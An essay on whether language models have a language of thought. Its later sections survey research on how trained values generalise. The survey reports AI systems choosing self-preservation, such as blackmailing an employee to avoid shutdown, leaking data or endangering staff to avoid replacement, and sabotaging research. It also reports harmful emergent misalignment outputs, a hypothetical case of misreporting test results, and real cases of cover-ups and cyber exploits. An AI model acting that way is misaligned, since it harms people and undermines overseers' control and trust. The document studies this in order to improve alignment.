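Fodor's hypothesis is about how people think. Features inside Claude could show that Claude has a language of thought, or they could strengthen or weaken the case that people have one. Those who see the features as support are mostly talking about models, while those who think neural networks have refuted the hypothesis are talking about people. The features may also be irrelevant to both questions.

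### Support: the words of an inner code

The case for support rests on experiments that manipulated the features. English features for heat worked in a French prompt, researchers could replace "small" with "hot" without changing the request for an opposite, and an averaged concept representation worked for both translation and definition. The words of a language of thought should behave this way, because they would belong to no spoken language and a thinker could swap them one at a time and use them in many kinds of thought.

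Anthropic comes closest to endorsing this reading in its remark about a "universal 'language of thought'". Goldstein and Levinstein cite the same research in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* when they argue that models meet one of Fodor's conditions, that a genuine mental representation must have causal powers.

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) adds some support, with four experiments on learning rules that combine conditions logically. Language models matched the way people learned these rules better than symbolic models did, even though the symbolic models had logical operations built in. The paper concludes that if logical concepts are part of what makes something a language of thought, some language models qualify. But this evidence is behavioural, and does not show that a model has a single component for "not" that works on every subject.

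The best reply is that a purely geometric space could produce the same results without any syntax. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare features to sliders. A sentence about the tall, symmetric, pyramidal peak of the Matterhorn raises the sliders for tallness, symmetry, pyramids and peaks, and a German translation could raise the same ones. But the sliders, like any unordered list of features, would have the same settings for "a tall man beside a small tower" and "a small man beside a tall tower".

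Even the antonym experiment could work geometrically. Suppose a model uses one number for size and another for temperature, so that "small" is (−1, 0), "large" is (1, 0), "hot" is (0, 1) and "cold" is (0, −1). Multiplying by −1 then turns each concept into its opposite in every language. The same operation works on different concepts, even though none of these representations has the structure of a sentence.

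Language models seem to have some map-like knowledge. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, grids of zeros containing a single 1. After seeing examples of only northerly or easterly positions, the model could also name southerly and westerly ones. In a similar test with colours, it learned to match names to numerical codes for blues from examples of reds. A person who knows which way is north on a map can likewise work out the other directions without a separate sentence about each.

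Shared multilingual features support the claim that models have an inner vocabulary, but a map-like space would explain them equally well. They are even weaker evidence for a language of thought in people, since models and people could share concepts simply because both learn about the same world.

### Refutation: systematic behaviour without built-in symbols

The classic argument for a language of thought is an inference from behaviour to mechanism. People think systematically, and symbols seemed to be the only good explanation, so people probably think in symbols. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that this inference no longer works, because networks with no built-in symbols now behave in the same ways.

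One of their examples is GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. About 67% of the sentences it wrote had a grammatical structure absent from its training data, and its new sentences were generally grammatical. Another example concerns inductive biases, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer one guess over another. A learner who is told that "1,2 → 3" is valid might guess that "3,4 → 5" is valid too, because it continues along the number line. Another learner might guess "3,4 → 3", which has more characters in common with the example. People can learn from a few examples because they start with useful biases, and until recently only models with built-in symbols could reproduce this. Networks trained on many small tasks can now acquire similar biases.

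Griffiths and colleagues conclude that defenders of the language of thought need new evidence, not that people have no language of thought. They still see a use for symbols in describing the problem that a mind solves. They borrow an example from the vision scientist David Marr, who pointed out that aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, while feathers and muscles explain how. Similarly, a grammar might correctly describe what speakers can do even if the mechanism in their heads contains no grammatical symbols.

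One objection is that the networks got their symbols from people. They train on sentences, mathematics and computer code, all of which have a syntax, and Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that this seems critical to the networks' success. If sentences have structure because the thoughts behind them do, a network could pick up the structure of human thought by imitating human writing. This would explain how networks succeed without anyone building symbols into them. However, it does little to support Fodor's view that the inner language is innate. Children also hear structured sentences, and a learner that can absorb structure from sentences does not need to be born with it.

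Fodor could answer that children hear far too few sentences to learn this way. They encounter perhaps 10 million to 100 million words, while large models train on trillions, at least 10,000 times as many. Models trained on only as many words as a child encounters have much weaker linguistic abilities. An innate language of thought might explain how children learn from so much less, but so might other innate biases or their experience of seeing and handling things.

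Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves raised a second objection, that a successful network may simply be implementing symbols. Griffiths and colleagues expect networks to fall somewhere between implementing symbols and doing without them. One of them, Thomas McCoy, has since led a study that found symbolic structure in seven language models. If its findings hold up, they refute the claim that someone must build symbols into a thinking machine, but leave open whether such a machine needs them.

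Finally, success in machines does not settle how people think. Beckmann and Queloz think that models differ radically from people because they run several mechanisms in parallel for one task, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59. The more unusual a model's methods are, the less we can learn about our own from its success. Its success does show that systematic behaviour alone cannot establish a language of thought, so defenders have to rely more on other evidence, such as the psychological findings surveyed by Quilty-Dunn and colleagues.

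### Does natural language do the work?

Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, argues that the success of language models shows that natural language is itself a powerful medium of thought. He observes that the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects are those trained extensively on language. He thinks this is because language leaves out most irrelevant detail. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store, while a low-quality 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million. The video also shows what the thief looked like, but a system that has to predict what happens next must first find the important fact among the pixels, whereas the message states it directly.

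Rothschild uses this argument against Fodor, who held that nobody could learn a first language without already having an inner one. Rothschild considers language models a "possibility proof" that such learning is possible, because they start without an inner language and learn to reason from text.

Language-neutral features count against the idea that all of a model's reasoning takes place in the words of a natural language. If Claude uses the same features to find the opposite of "small" and "petit", it is not thinking in either English or French at that stage. But the features are compatible with Rothschild's main claim, that learning from language is what makes general reasoning possible. An untrained network has no feature for smallness, and the text-only models in these experiments acquired theirs from text. These models developed their inner vocabulary by learning natural languages,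 which is the reverse of the order Fodor thought necessary.

Researchers could examine this order more closely by studying copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Rothschild's view would gain support if neutral features appeared only after the model could use the corresponding words in each language. If the features appeared first and the model then attached words to them, learning would look a little more like Fodor's account, although the features would still not be innate.

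Natural language also has a more direct role in models that write out their reasoning. Such a model may use language-neutral features to compute each word, but it carries its conclusions from step to step in English or Hebrew sentences, and the choice of language affects its answers. Rothschild added in 2026 that reasoning models support his argument. In these models, neutral representations seem to handle the short steps, while natural language helps to connect them.

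Rothschild is cautious about applying his argument to people. Models have much less innate structure than humans and train on far more text, and infants and animals can reason about objects, agents and causes without words. His argument is also compatible with some kinds of language of thought. Piccinini notes that followers of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky regard the inner language as a natural language that a person has learned and internalised. Rothschild's argument challenges Fodor's innate Mentalese but fits well with this version.

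### A different question: vocabulary, grammar and explanation

Both the support and refutation readings may infer too much from the features. Features for smallness and heat are vocabulary, but the language of thought hypothesis also requires a grammar. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for an explanation of why certain abilities always occur together, which no list of features can provide. On this reading, Anthropic's discovery about translation and concepts is interesting but does not advance the older debate.

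Beckmann and Queloz's account of machine understanding helps to show what is missing. They distinguish three tiers:

- Conceptual understanding connects the different ways in which something can appear. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in an earlier Claude model responded to its name, to descriptions in several languages and to photographs.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
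- Principled understanding replaces a collection of memorised facts with a procedure that covers them all.

Shared multilingual features belong to the conceptual tier. Grammar starts to matter when a model represents facts, because a fact about Michael Jordan applies a predicate to a subject. But a model could get many facts right merely by associating words, such as "Michael Jordan" with "basketball".

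The binding experiments challenge the claim that researchers have found only a vocabulary. Until recently, the evidence from large models mostly concerned which things belong together, not who did what to whom. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested roles directly in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They examined whether ordinary language models have come to use the kind of sums that Paul Smolensky, a co-author, proposed in 1990.

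The researchers first choose a set of roles, such as "subject adjective" and "object adjective". They then train a formula to imitate the model's activations:

activation ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

The f's and r's are filler and role vectors, as in Smolensky's scheme, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift their sum to fit the model's activation space. If the formula captures what matters, the model should still work when the formula's output replaces the real activations. In GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, this replacement lowered accuracy by no more than 2.4 percentage points on any of six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language.

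McCoy and colleagues then edited individual parts of the sum. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the part for "polite" as an object adjective and added the part for "polite" as a subject adjective. GPT-OSS then continued as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Such edits succeeded 98% of the time for adjectives, 96% for relative clauses and 89% for prepositional phrases. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit, including changes to numbers and computer code, was 90%.

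These results could still arise if the model had a separate feature for every pairing, such as "scientist as subject". To check this, the researchers trained the formula with some pairings left out, so that "scientist", for example, might appear in other roles but never as the subject. If the model represented each pairing separately, the formula could not predict the missing ones. With three pairings missing, it could at best assign the three leftover words to the three empty places at random, and would be right one time in six. The formula did substantially better than chance on lists and sentences in large language models. The models therefore seem to use the same symbol for John, at least approximately, whether he is the subject or the object.

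This is good evidence for role-filler independence, a mark of a language of thought that the antonym experiments could not test. The researchers could also replace one noun in a sentence with two clauses, each with its own subject, verb and object, by editing the vector at the final full stop. Denning and colleagues had found little sign of roles at the same position in older models, but their test could have missed them.

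The experiment has limits. The researchers chose the roles to suit each task, and simpler roles based on word order imitated the model fairly well. However, edits that moved words in a way that respected word order but ignored sentence structure mostly failed. The edited model also performed one set task at a time, so the results do not show that it would draw every further conclusion from a changed sentence. The language tasks used English. Using the English vector for "subject adjective" to edit a French sentence would show whether models share grammatical roles between languages as well as concepts.

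A language of thought also needs operations that respond to structure. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if language models think at all, they only associate. Thinking of "pepper" on hearing "salt" is an association, while concluding that the ground is wet because it rained and rain makes the ground wet is an inference. On one influential account, making an inference means following a rule that would work equally well for any subject. Gottlieb and colleagues distinguish inferences from associations by what can change them. Giving reasons can change an inference, but changing an association takes something more like conditioning, and they hold that only something like conditioning can change a model's transitions.

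Evidence from inside models makes it hard to accept that they merely associate in every case. Millière and Buckner regard the small network that traced variables through computer programs as a clear example of a procedure that does not depend on content. They also cite evidence that large models have a general mechanism for syllogisms, but that knowledge stored elsewhere can override it. Many people also accept the invalid argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers, because its conclusion is true. Such mistakes therefore can't show that models merely associate unless they also show that people do.

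The demand for an explanation is harder to meet. McCoy and colleagues found role-filler structure in three types of small network and in seven large language models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one design. Training may produce it. Beckmann and Queloz describe networks that first memorise their examples and later, often suddenly, begin to solve new ones. The networks' internal complexity falls at the same time, as one would expect if a general procedure had replaced many separate facts. This fits the argument that a network with limited capacity does better to reuse parts than to store every thought separately. Fodor and McLaughlin would object that a different training regime could produce an unsystematic network. That is true, but Aizawa showed that a classical machine can be unsystematic too.

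Shortly before McCoy and colleagues published their study, Millière and Buckner considered it still debatable whether transformers are classical machines with a language of thought. The new results do not settle whether transformers are classical, because they describe the model's representations much better than the rules that operate on them. But they make it hard to argue that models have only a vocabulary. The "different question" reading is right about multilingual features by themselves but wrong about language models as a whole. Piccinini's nonclassical version of the language of thought, which has language-like structure in a medium that is not digital, now fits the evidence best.

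### What follows for belief

Fodor held that believing or wanting something is a relation to an inner sentence. If language models have no inner sentences, they have no beliefs or desires in this sense. They would also have no values, if valuing something, such as honesty, means having an inner sentence about it that guides what one does.

Other philosophers explain belief by inner representations without requiring a language of thought. Goldstein and Levinstein call this broader view representationalism. As they describe it, a believer needs an internal state that represents something as being the case and plays the right causal role. The state might be more like a map than a sentence, since a map can also be accurate or inaccurate. On this view, a model could have beliefs even if researchers found no language of thought inside it.

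Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour, whatever kind of inner states it has. Goldstein and Levinstein point to coding agents, which divide a task into smaller goals, test their work and revise their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a file has a bug and wants to fix it. However, its goals come from the user's instructions, and its behaviour may reflect a mix of influences from training and prompts rather than a coherent set of desires.

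Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answers or behavior. One possible response is that each conversation creates a new agent with its own beliefs, so a model that values honesty in one conversation might not in the next. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it does not believe, which would make its stated values poor evidence of its real ones.

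They think the question is easier for representationalists to answer, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model. But finding a belief is difficult even with full access. Millière and Buckner report four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for an internal state to count as belief-like. The state should track the truth, fit logically with the model's other such states, be readable by the same method across different subjects, and guide what the model says. Existing methods don't meet this standard. Some classifiers that had learned to detect true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. A classifier that responds to the topic and ignores "not" would make this mistake, labeling "Paris is not in France" as true.

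These views suggest different ways to check a model's values. Someone who agrees with Fodor would look for an inner sentence against deceiving people and test whether its parts combine with new speakers, victims and languages. An interpretationist would look at whether the model avoids deception in many situations, and could attribute the value to it even if no such sentence existed.

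## Do values learned from examples extend to new situations?

Systematicity concerns what a mind can think. A mind that can think of helping its user can also think of harming its user, since both thoughts combine familiar parts. A value, however, is partly a tendency to act on one thought rather than on another that is equally available. As the philosopher Matthieu Queloz notes in *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025), Fodor claimed a symmetry between thinkers' capacities, not between their actual mental states. For example, anyone who can think that humans walk dogs can also think that dogs walk humans, though hardly anyone believes the second.

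Understanding deception well helps a model avoid it but would also help the model practise it, so a language of thought would not be enough to give a model good values. But once training has made a model act on a rule, how the model represents that rule affects which other situations the model will apply it in.

### One rule, three learners

Suppose developers want a model to follow the rule "do not deceive the people you work for". They fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. These are customer-service chats in which the assistant admits that parcels are late or refunds have failed. Three very different learners could behave perfectly in these chats.

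One learner is systematic and has the right concept of deception, roughly making someone believe something false on purpose. It can combine this concept with any deceiver, victim or method. A second learner is equally systematic but takes deceiving to mean saying something false. The third is punctate, meaning that it has learned what to say about parcels and refunds but has no general concept that connects them.

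| Situation | Right concept | Slightly wrong concept | Punctate learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer asks in a chat whether a late parcel has left the warehouse. | Tells the truth | Tells the truth | Tells the truth |
| The model is working alone on a company's files and could add a false entry to a safety log. | Does not add it | Does not add it | Could do either |
| A manager asks whether some software passed its tests, and the model ran only the easy ones. | Mentions the tests it skipped | Replies that the software passed every test it ran | Could do either |
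| The model could delete the log entry that records its own mistake. | Leaves it alone | May delete it, since deleting an entry says nothing false | Could do either |

If a model learns that deception means saying something false, its concept is slightly wrong, and it will make the same mistake in every industry and format. An auditor who tries a single misleading but true statement will discover the mistake, and a few corrective examples should remove it everywhere. But if the auditor has the same wrong concept, they won't think to try such a statement, and the model will pass every test.

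The punctate learner's failures depend on how far a situation is from its training examples. A hundred tests on parcels would not show how it handles safety logs, and correcting its behavior with logs would not improve its answers to managers.

A model could also have exactly the right concept of deception and still deceive people, because nothing has made it act on the rule. In that case, better examples of what counts as deception would not help.

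### Principles that fit together

Queloz distinguishes four things that people can mean by the systematicity of thought:

1. A symmetry in a thinker's abilities, as with John and Mary.
2. The inner structure of a single thought.
3. The way many thoughts fit together into a whole, as in a good scientific theory.
4. An ideal that thinkers should aim at, even though nobody fully achieves it, of making their thoughts fit together in this way.

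The debate between Fodor and the connectionists concerned the first two. Queloz thinks the last two matter more for AI, and lists five measures of how well a body of thought fits together. It should be free of contradictions, its parts should support one another, it should have no obvious gaps, general principles should cover the particular cases, and those principles should be few. He calls building networks that work toward these standards the "hard systematicity challenge".

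A model could meet Fodor's standard and fail this one. For example, it might accept both "never mislead a customer" and "hide delays from customers when a manager asks". Both rules are well formed, and the model could apply each to any customer, but they conflict when a manager asks it to hide a delay. Queloz observes that developers mostly reward consistency within a single response, so a model may contradict in one conversation what it said in another.

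Aiming for coherence could help a model correct its own values. If it noticed that its reason for not lying also applies to true but misleading statements, it could correct its concept of deception without new examples. But coherence alone does not make values good, since a model that consistently aimed to deceive everyone could score well on all five measures. Queloz also acknowledges that philosophers such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams have doubted whether more systematic ethical thinking is more rational.

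### Refusing blackmail, with and without reasons

Anthropic has tested how far trained values extend by placing Claude in fictional dilemmas. In one, Claude handles a company's email and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut Claude down and is having an affair. Claude could use this to blackmail him. Other dilemmas tempt Claude to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models on safety examples that were nearly all ordinary chats, in which Claude did not use tools such as email.

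In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of additional training and measured its average rate of misbehavior across the three dilemmas.

| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in very similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals in very similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
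| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The weak effect of plain refusals is surprising, because even a punctate learner should do well close to its training examples. In many of those examples, the assistant ignored the opportunity to misbehave. To get better responses, the researchers instructed Claude to be open, honest and respectful of rules when writing them, then removed these instructions before training. The new responses more often discussed why the tempting action would be wrong.

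The advice examples differed much more from the test. In them, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude only had to offer advice. In the test, Claude itself faced the dilemma and had to act. Moving from "you should not use his secret against him" to "I should not use his secret against him" only requires changing who fills one role, which a systematic learner should be able to do. A simpler explanation is that training made Claude more like a thoughtful, decent character, who would both give good advice and behave well.

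The quality of the advice mattered. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When they skipped this step, misbehavior rose from about 1% to 19%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resembles the punctate learner. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training. But it illustrates why Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train a model on dilemmas like those in the test, since this can stop the misbehavior the test measures without fixing the underlying problem.

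They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on both lowered one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though neither targeted blackmail. The improvements from such documents lasted through later training by trial and error. The values did extend to a new situation, but far from reliably.

### Two values from the same cheese

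Examples of good behavior usually fit more than one rule. The customer-service chats fit both "do not create false beliefs" and "do not say anything false", so a model needs other information to learn which rule to follow. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can get this information from documents it is trained on before the examples.

The researchers started with two copies of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They trained one copy on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a taste for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed the same preferences to a taste for American things. They then trained both copies on identical chats in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

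The first copy favoured affordable options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Each copy extended its value to subjects the cheese examples did not cover, and no one could have told from those examples which value a copy would adopt.

Copies of the model trained on the documents but not on the cheese examples showed the values less strongly. This fits the distinction between capacity and disposition. The model learned what each value is from the documents, and the examples made it more likely to act on that value. The documents stated each value outright, so the experiment does not show that a model could infer the intended value from examples alone.

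The method also reduced more serious misbehavior. Li and colleagues wrote a document on how an AI should think about its own replacement. They trained two 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, on texts discussing the document, then on simple conversations that showed the right attitude. In the test, the models acted as email agents, discovered that a company might replace them, and could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent it. Misbehavior fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the texts, lowered it only to 48% and 14%, respectively.

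With enough of these conversations, Qwen3 did equally well without the documents. Reading an explanation first may therefore be unnecessary for learning the value, though it may greatly reduce the number of conversations needed.

Li and colleagues also tested whether explaining rules works better than making them more detailed. They wrote three versions of a document with the same five rules: one with the rules alone, one that explained the reasons for them, and one of equal length that added more specific rules. The explanations and the specific rules both reduced misbehavior compared with the rules alone. Explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify causing harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of such reasoning was 20% with the rules alone, 12% with more specific rules and 2% with explanations.

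### From insecure code to advice about husbands

Bad values learned from examples can spread further than good ones, even when nobody intends them to. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. One answer stated that AIs should enslave humans, and another suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of their husband.

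The researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time after this fine-tuning, and gave none before it. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time after fine-tuning.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to use in teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the model responds to the intent the answers seem to reveal as well as their content.

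None of the three learners would behave like this. A punctate learner would write insecure code in response to similar requests. A systematic learner with a concept of insecure code would extend it to new programs and programming languages, but the concept doesn't apply to an unhappy marriage. Something must connect insecure code to the marriage, such as a general aim of harming people or a picture of the kind of assistant that would write such code.

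In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why training finds the broad solution, in which a model misbehaves across subjects. They could train a model to misbehave on only one subject, but only by adding a Kullback–Leibler penalty on changes in the model's predictions. The broad solution fitted the training examples better and was more stable when they perturbed it.

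This resembles Goodale and Mascarenhas's argument that gaps make a grammar longer. "Give harmful advice about medicine but not about anything else" is a more complicated policy than "give harmful advice". If training favours simple solutions, both good and bad values will tend to extend to new situations. But what counts as simple depends on the concepts and characters the model already represents.

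### Removing a reckless character

According to one explanation, a model learns from pretraining to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this view in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*. On this view, training on bad examples would affect behavior in new situations because it changes which character the model portrays. Betley and colleagues describe some evidence for this from sparse autoencoders. Training on tasks such as writing insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which then became active on unrelated questions.

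In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested the idea with an intervention on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model processed the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical, any difference in its activations reflected how the model represented the speaker.

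Nadaf repeated this with many answers on four subjects and, for each subject, found the few directions that accounted for most of the difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sets of directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with about 0.0008 for random directions. The model therefore represented recklessness in partly the same way across subjects before any training on bad examples.

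The next step was to remove these directions while the model was learning to give harmful advice. If u is a direction of length 1 and h is an activation, removing u gives

h − (h · u)u

For example, if h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), then h · u is 3 and the result is (0, 4). The model keeps everything except the part that lies along u.

| Treatment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful advice | 27.7% |
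| Same fine-tuning, persona directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Same fine-tuning, random directions removed throughout | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona directions added | up to 45.4% |

The last row shows that the directions can produce broad misalignment without any bad examples. When Nadaf removed them only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by about a third. The directions seem to matter more for learning the misaligned disposition than for expressing it, although removal after training might be a weaker method.

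With the directions removed, the model also failed to learn the harmful advice in the training examples, which is an important weakness of the experiment. The model may have lost the ability to portray a reckless adviser at all, in which case it did not learn the narrow lesson while avoiding the broad one. All the measurements also come from a single model.

Nadaf describes the character explanation as a kind of inference, in which the training examples are evidence about who is speaking. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the assistant is malicious rather than careful, and a malicious assistant is 20 times as likely as a careful one to leave an unexplained security flaw. Three such flaws multiply the odds by 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000, so they become 8 to 1 that the assistant is malicious. If the user has asked for insecure code, a careful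 assistant would supply it too, so the examples don't change the odds.

The same reasoning might explain why Claude learned so little from examples of plain refusals. An assistant that had not noticed the opportunity for blackmail would not have blackmailed anyone either, so the examples are weak evidence of a principled character. A refusal that gives reasons is stronger evidence.

Nadaf's other results support this account only weakly. The first step of training on insecure code pushed the model slightly more towards misaligned answers than the first step on the same code provided for teaching. By the end of training, this difference had disappeared or reversed, with misaligned answers at 1.8–5.2% for insecure code and 4.5–8.0% for the teaching version.

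### Answer length, format and name

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Emergent Mirage* that emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier studies suggested. They trained the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and more risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model a second time.

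They also did not find a sudden change inside the model that reliably coincided with the change in its behavior, although earlier work had reported one. Their results are a good reason to distrust claims of quick, permanent cures. They are weaker evidence against emergent misalignment itself, which Rao and colleagues reproduced. Most of their work used one model and one set of questions about money.

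The measured rates depend heavily on the questions, and also on their format. Nadaf points out that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the original study's eight selected questions but only 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on sequences of numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and the misalignment was strongest when the test questions resembled the training examples in form. Models trained on insecure code misbehaved more often when the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python code.

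Good behavior can be just as sensitive to format. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of Claude's safety training. Claude never needed the tools, but its behavior in the fictional dilemmas improved faster. A model that had learned a general rule against causing harm should not need training with irrelevant tools to apply that rule when tools are available.

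Misalignment also spreads unevenly between kinds of task. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on harmful answers that combined one of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with one of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). A model trained on harmful tutoring in one subject often became a harmful tutor in the others, but it misbehaved less when asked to write critiques. This is partly because some requests leave little room for harm. It is hard, for example, to summarise a passage of mathematics harmfully without writing nonsense. But that does not fully explain why misbehaviour was usually most common when the training and test tasks matched.

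Misaligned models do not all misbehave in the same way. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery, in eight models after training on 13 sets of examples. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviors they showed. These differences would require several bad characters, or a character whose traits can vary separately, rather than a single switch between a good character and a bad one.

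### Character or composition?

If values spread through compositional structure, a change in a value should extend to other things that share the relevant concept. The cheese experiment fits this prediction well. A model can apply "affordable" to a cheese, a painting or a train ticket, and the learned value extended to new things that are affordable. Saying instead that the model adopted a thrifty character adds little to the explanation.

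Emergent misalignment is harder to explain by composition. A defender of composition could suggest that the model learns a general rule such as "harm people", which covers insecure code, dangerous advice and praise for tyrants. This rule would also explain why training on insecure code does not misalign the model when a teacher asks for the code. But Nadaf obtained the persona directions by changing the description of the speaker while keeping the answer the same. If only the general rule mattered, directions for who is speaking should not have had such a large effect.

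Claude's behavior under other names also supports the character explanation. In a test where an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, although the situation and the relevant moral concepts were the same under every name. Kutasov and colleagues also found that, even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Anthropic is confident that selecting a character is an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that it is a complete explanation.

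Training a good character may not be enough, although the character explanation might suggest otherwise. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works on interpretability at Anthropic, led the study that found Claude's multilingual features, and helped write *The Persona Selection Model*. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

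Good examples can generalize poorly even if bad behavior spreads widely. A model that already portrays a helpful assistant can fit most new examples of good behavior without changing its character, for instance by learning one more habit. It has more difficulty fitting thousands of examples of unexplained harm that way. If this is right, good examples generalize further when they reveal something new about the character, as reasons and stories can. This explanation is a conjecture, and Domingues and colleagues describe the cause of emergent misalignment as contested.

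The evidence best supports the view that character has more influence than compositional structure on which values a model acts on, while compositional structure lets the model apply those values to particular cases. To blackmail Kyle, a model has to represent who is having the affair, who would suffer if it became known, and who can cancel the shutdown. A decent assistant needs the same representations to recognise that the plan is blackmail. Better structure would make a model more effective whether its character is good or bad. It could also make a good character more dependable, because the model would be less likely to miss that a rule applies.

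This reading suggests that auditors should test models in different situations as well as on different subjects. A model that is honest about medicine will probably be honest about finance, but it may behave differently when it has another name, plays a part in a story, or uses tools instead of talking. The punctate learner would fail on unfamiliar subjects, whereas a model with an insecure character would fail when it stops portraying that character.

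Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a model on examples that show honesty but no other virtue. They would then test its honesty with new people, methods and tasks, along with unrelated virtues such as respect for privacy. If only honesty improved, the model would have extended a concept. If the other virtues improved as much, a change of character would be the better explanation. Repeating the training with the persona directions removed, as Nadaf did for harmful advice, would show whether honesty can still extend to new cases.

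## Do trained values carry over to other languages?

Changing the language of a question is the most direct test of whether shared features carry values. Translation keeps the people, facts and right answer the same, while changing the task, name or format usually changes the situation too. If a model attaches "do not deceive" to a concept of deception that English and Hindi share, training it to be honest in English should also make it more honest in Hindi. Likewise, a model that learns to do harm in English should become more harmful in Hindi. If the model has attached the value only to English wording, neither effect should appear.

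Finding that trained values carry over to other languages would not show whether a concept or a character had carried over. A model might represent a reckless speaker the same way in every language, in which case a change of character in English would affect its behavior in all of them.

Transfer can also be partial. Suppose that training raises a model's rate of harmful answers in proportion to how far its activation extends along some direction u. In an invented example, the activation for the same question has a dot product with u of 1.0 in English, 0.8 in Portuguese and 0.3 in Yoruba. If training raised the rate by 20 percentage points in English, it would raise it by 16 in Portuguese and 6 in Yoruba. The amount of transfer would depend on how much each language uses u, regardless of how many other features the languages share.

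### Harmful English text and Tiny Aya

Tiny Aya is a family of open models from Cohere that have 3.35 billion parameters and support more than 70 languages. In *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Joana da Matta, Anu Adesina and colleagues fine-tuned these models on harmful English text. They then looked for emergent misalignment, the broad bad behavior that can follow such narrow training, in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba.

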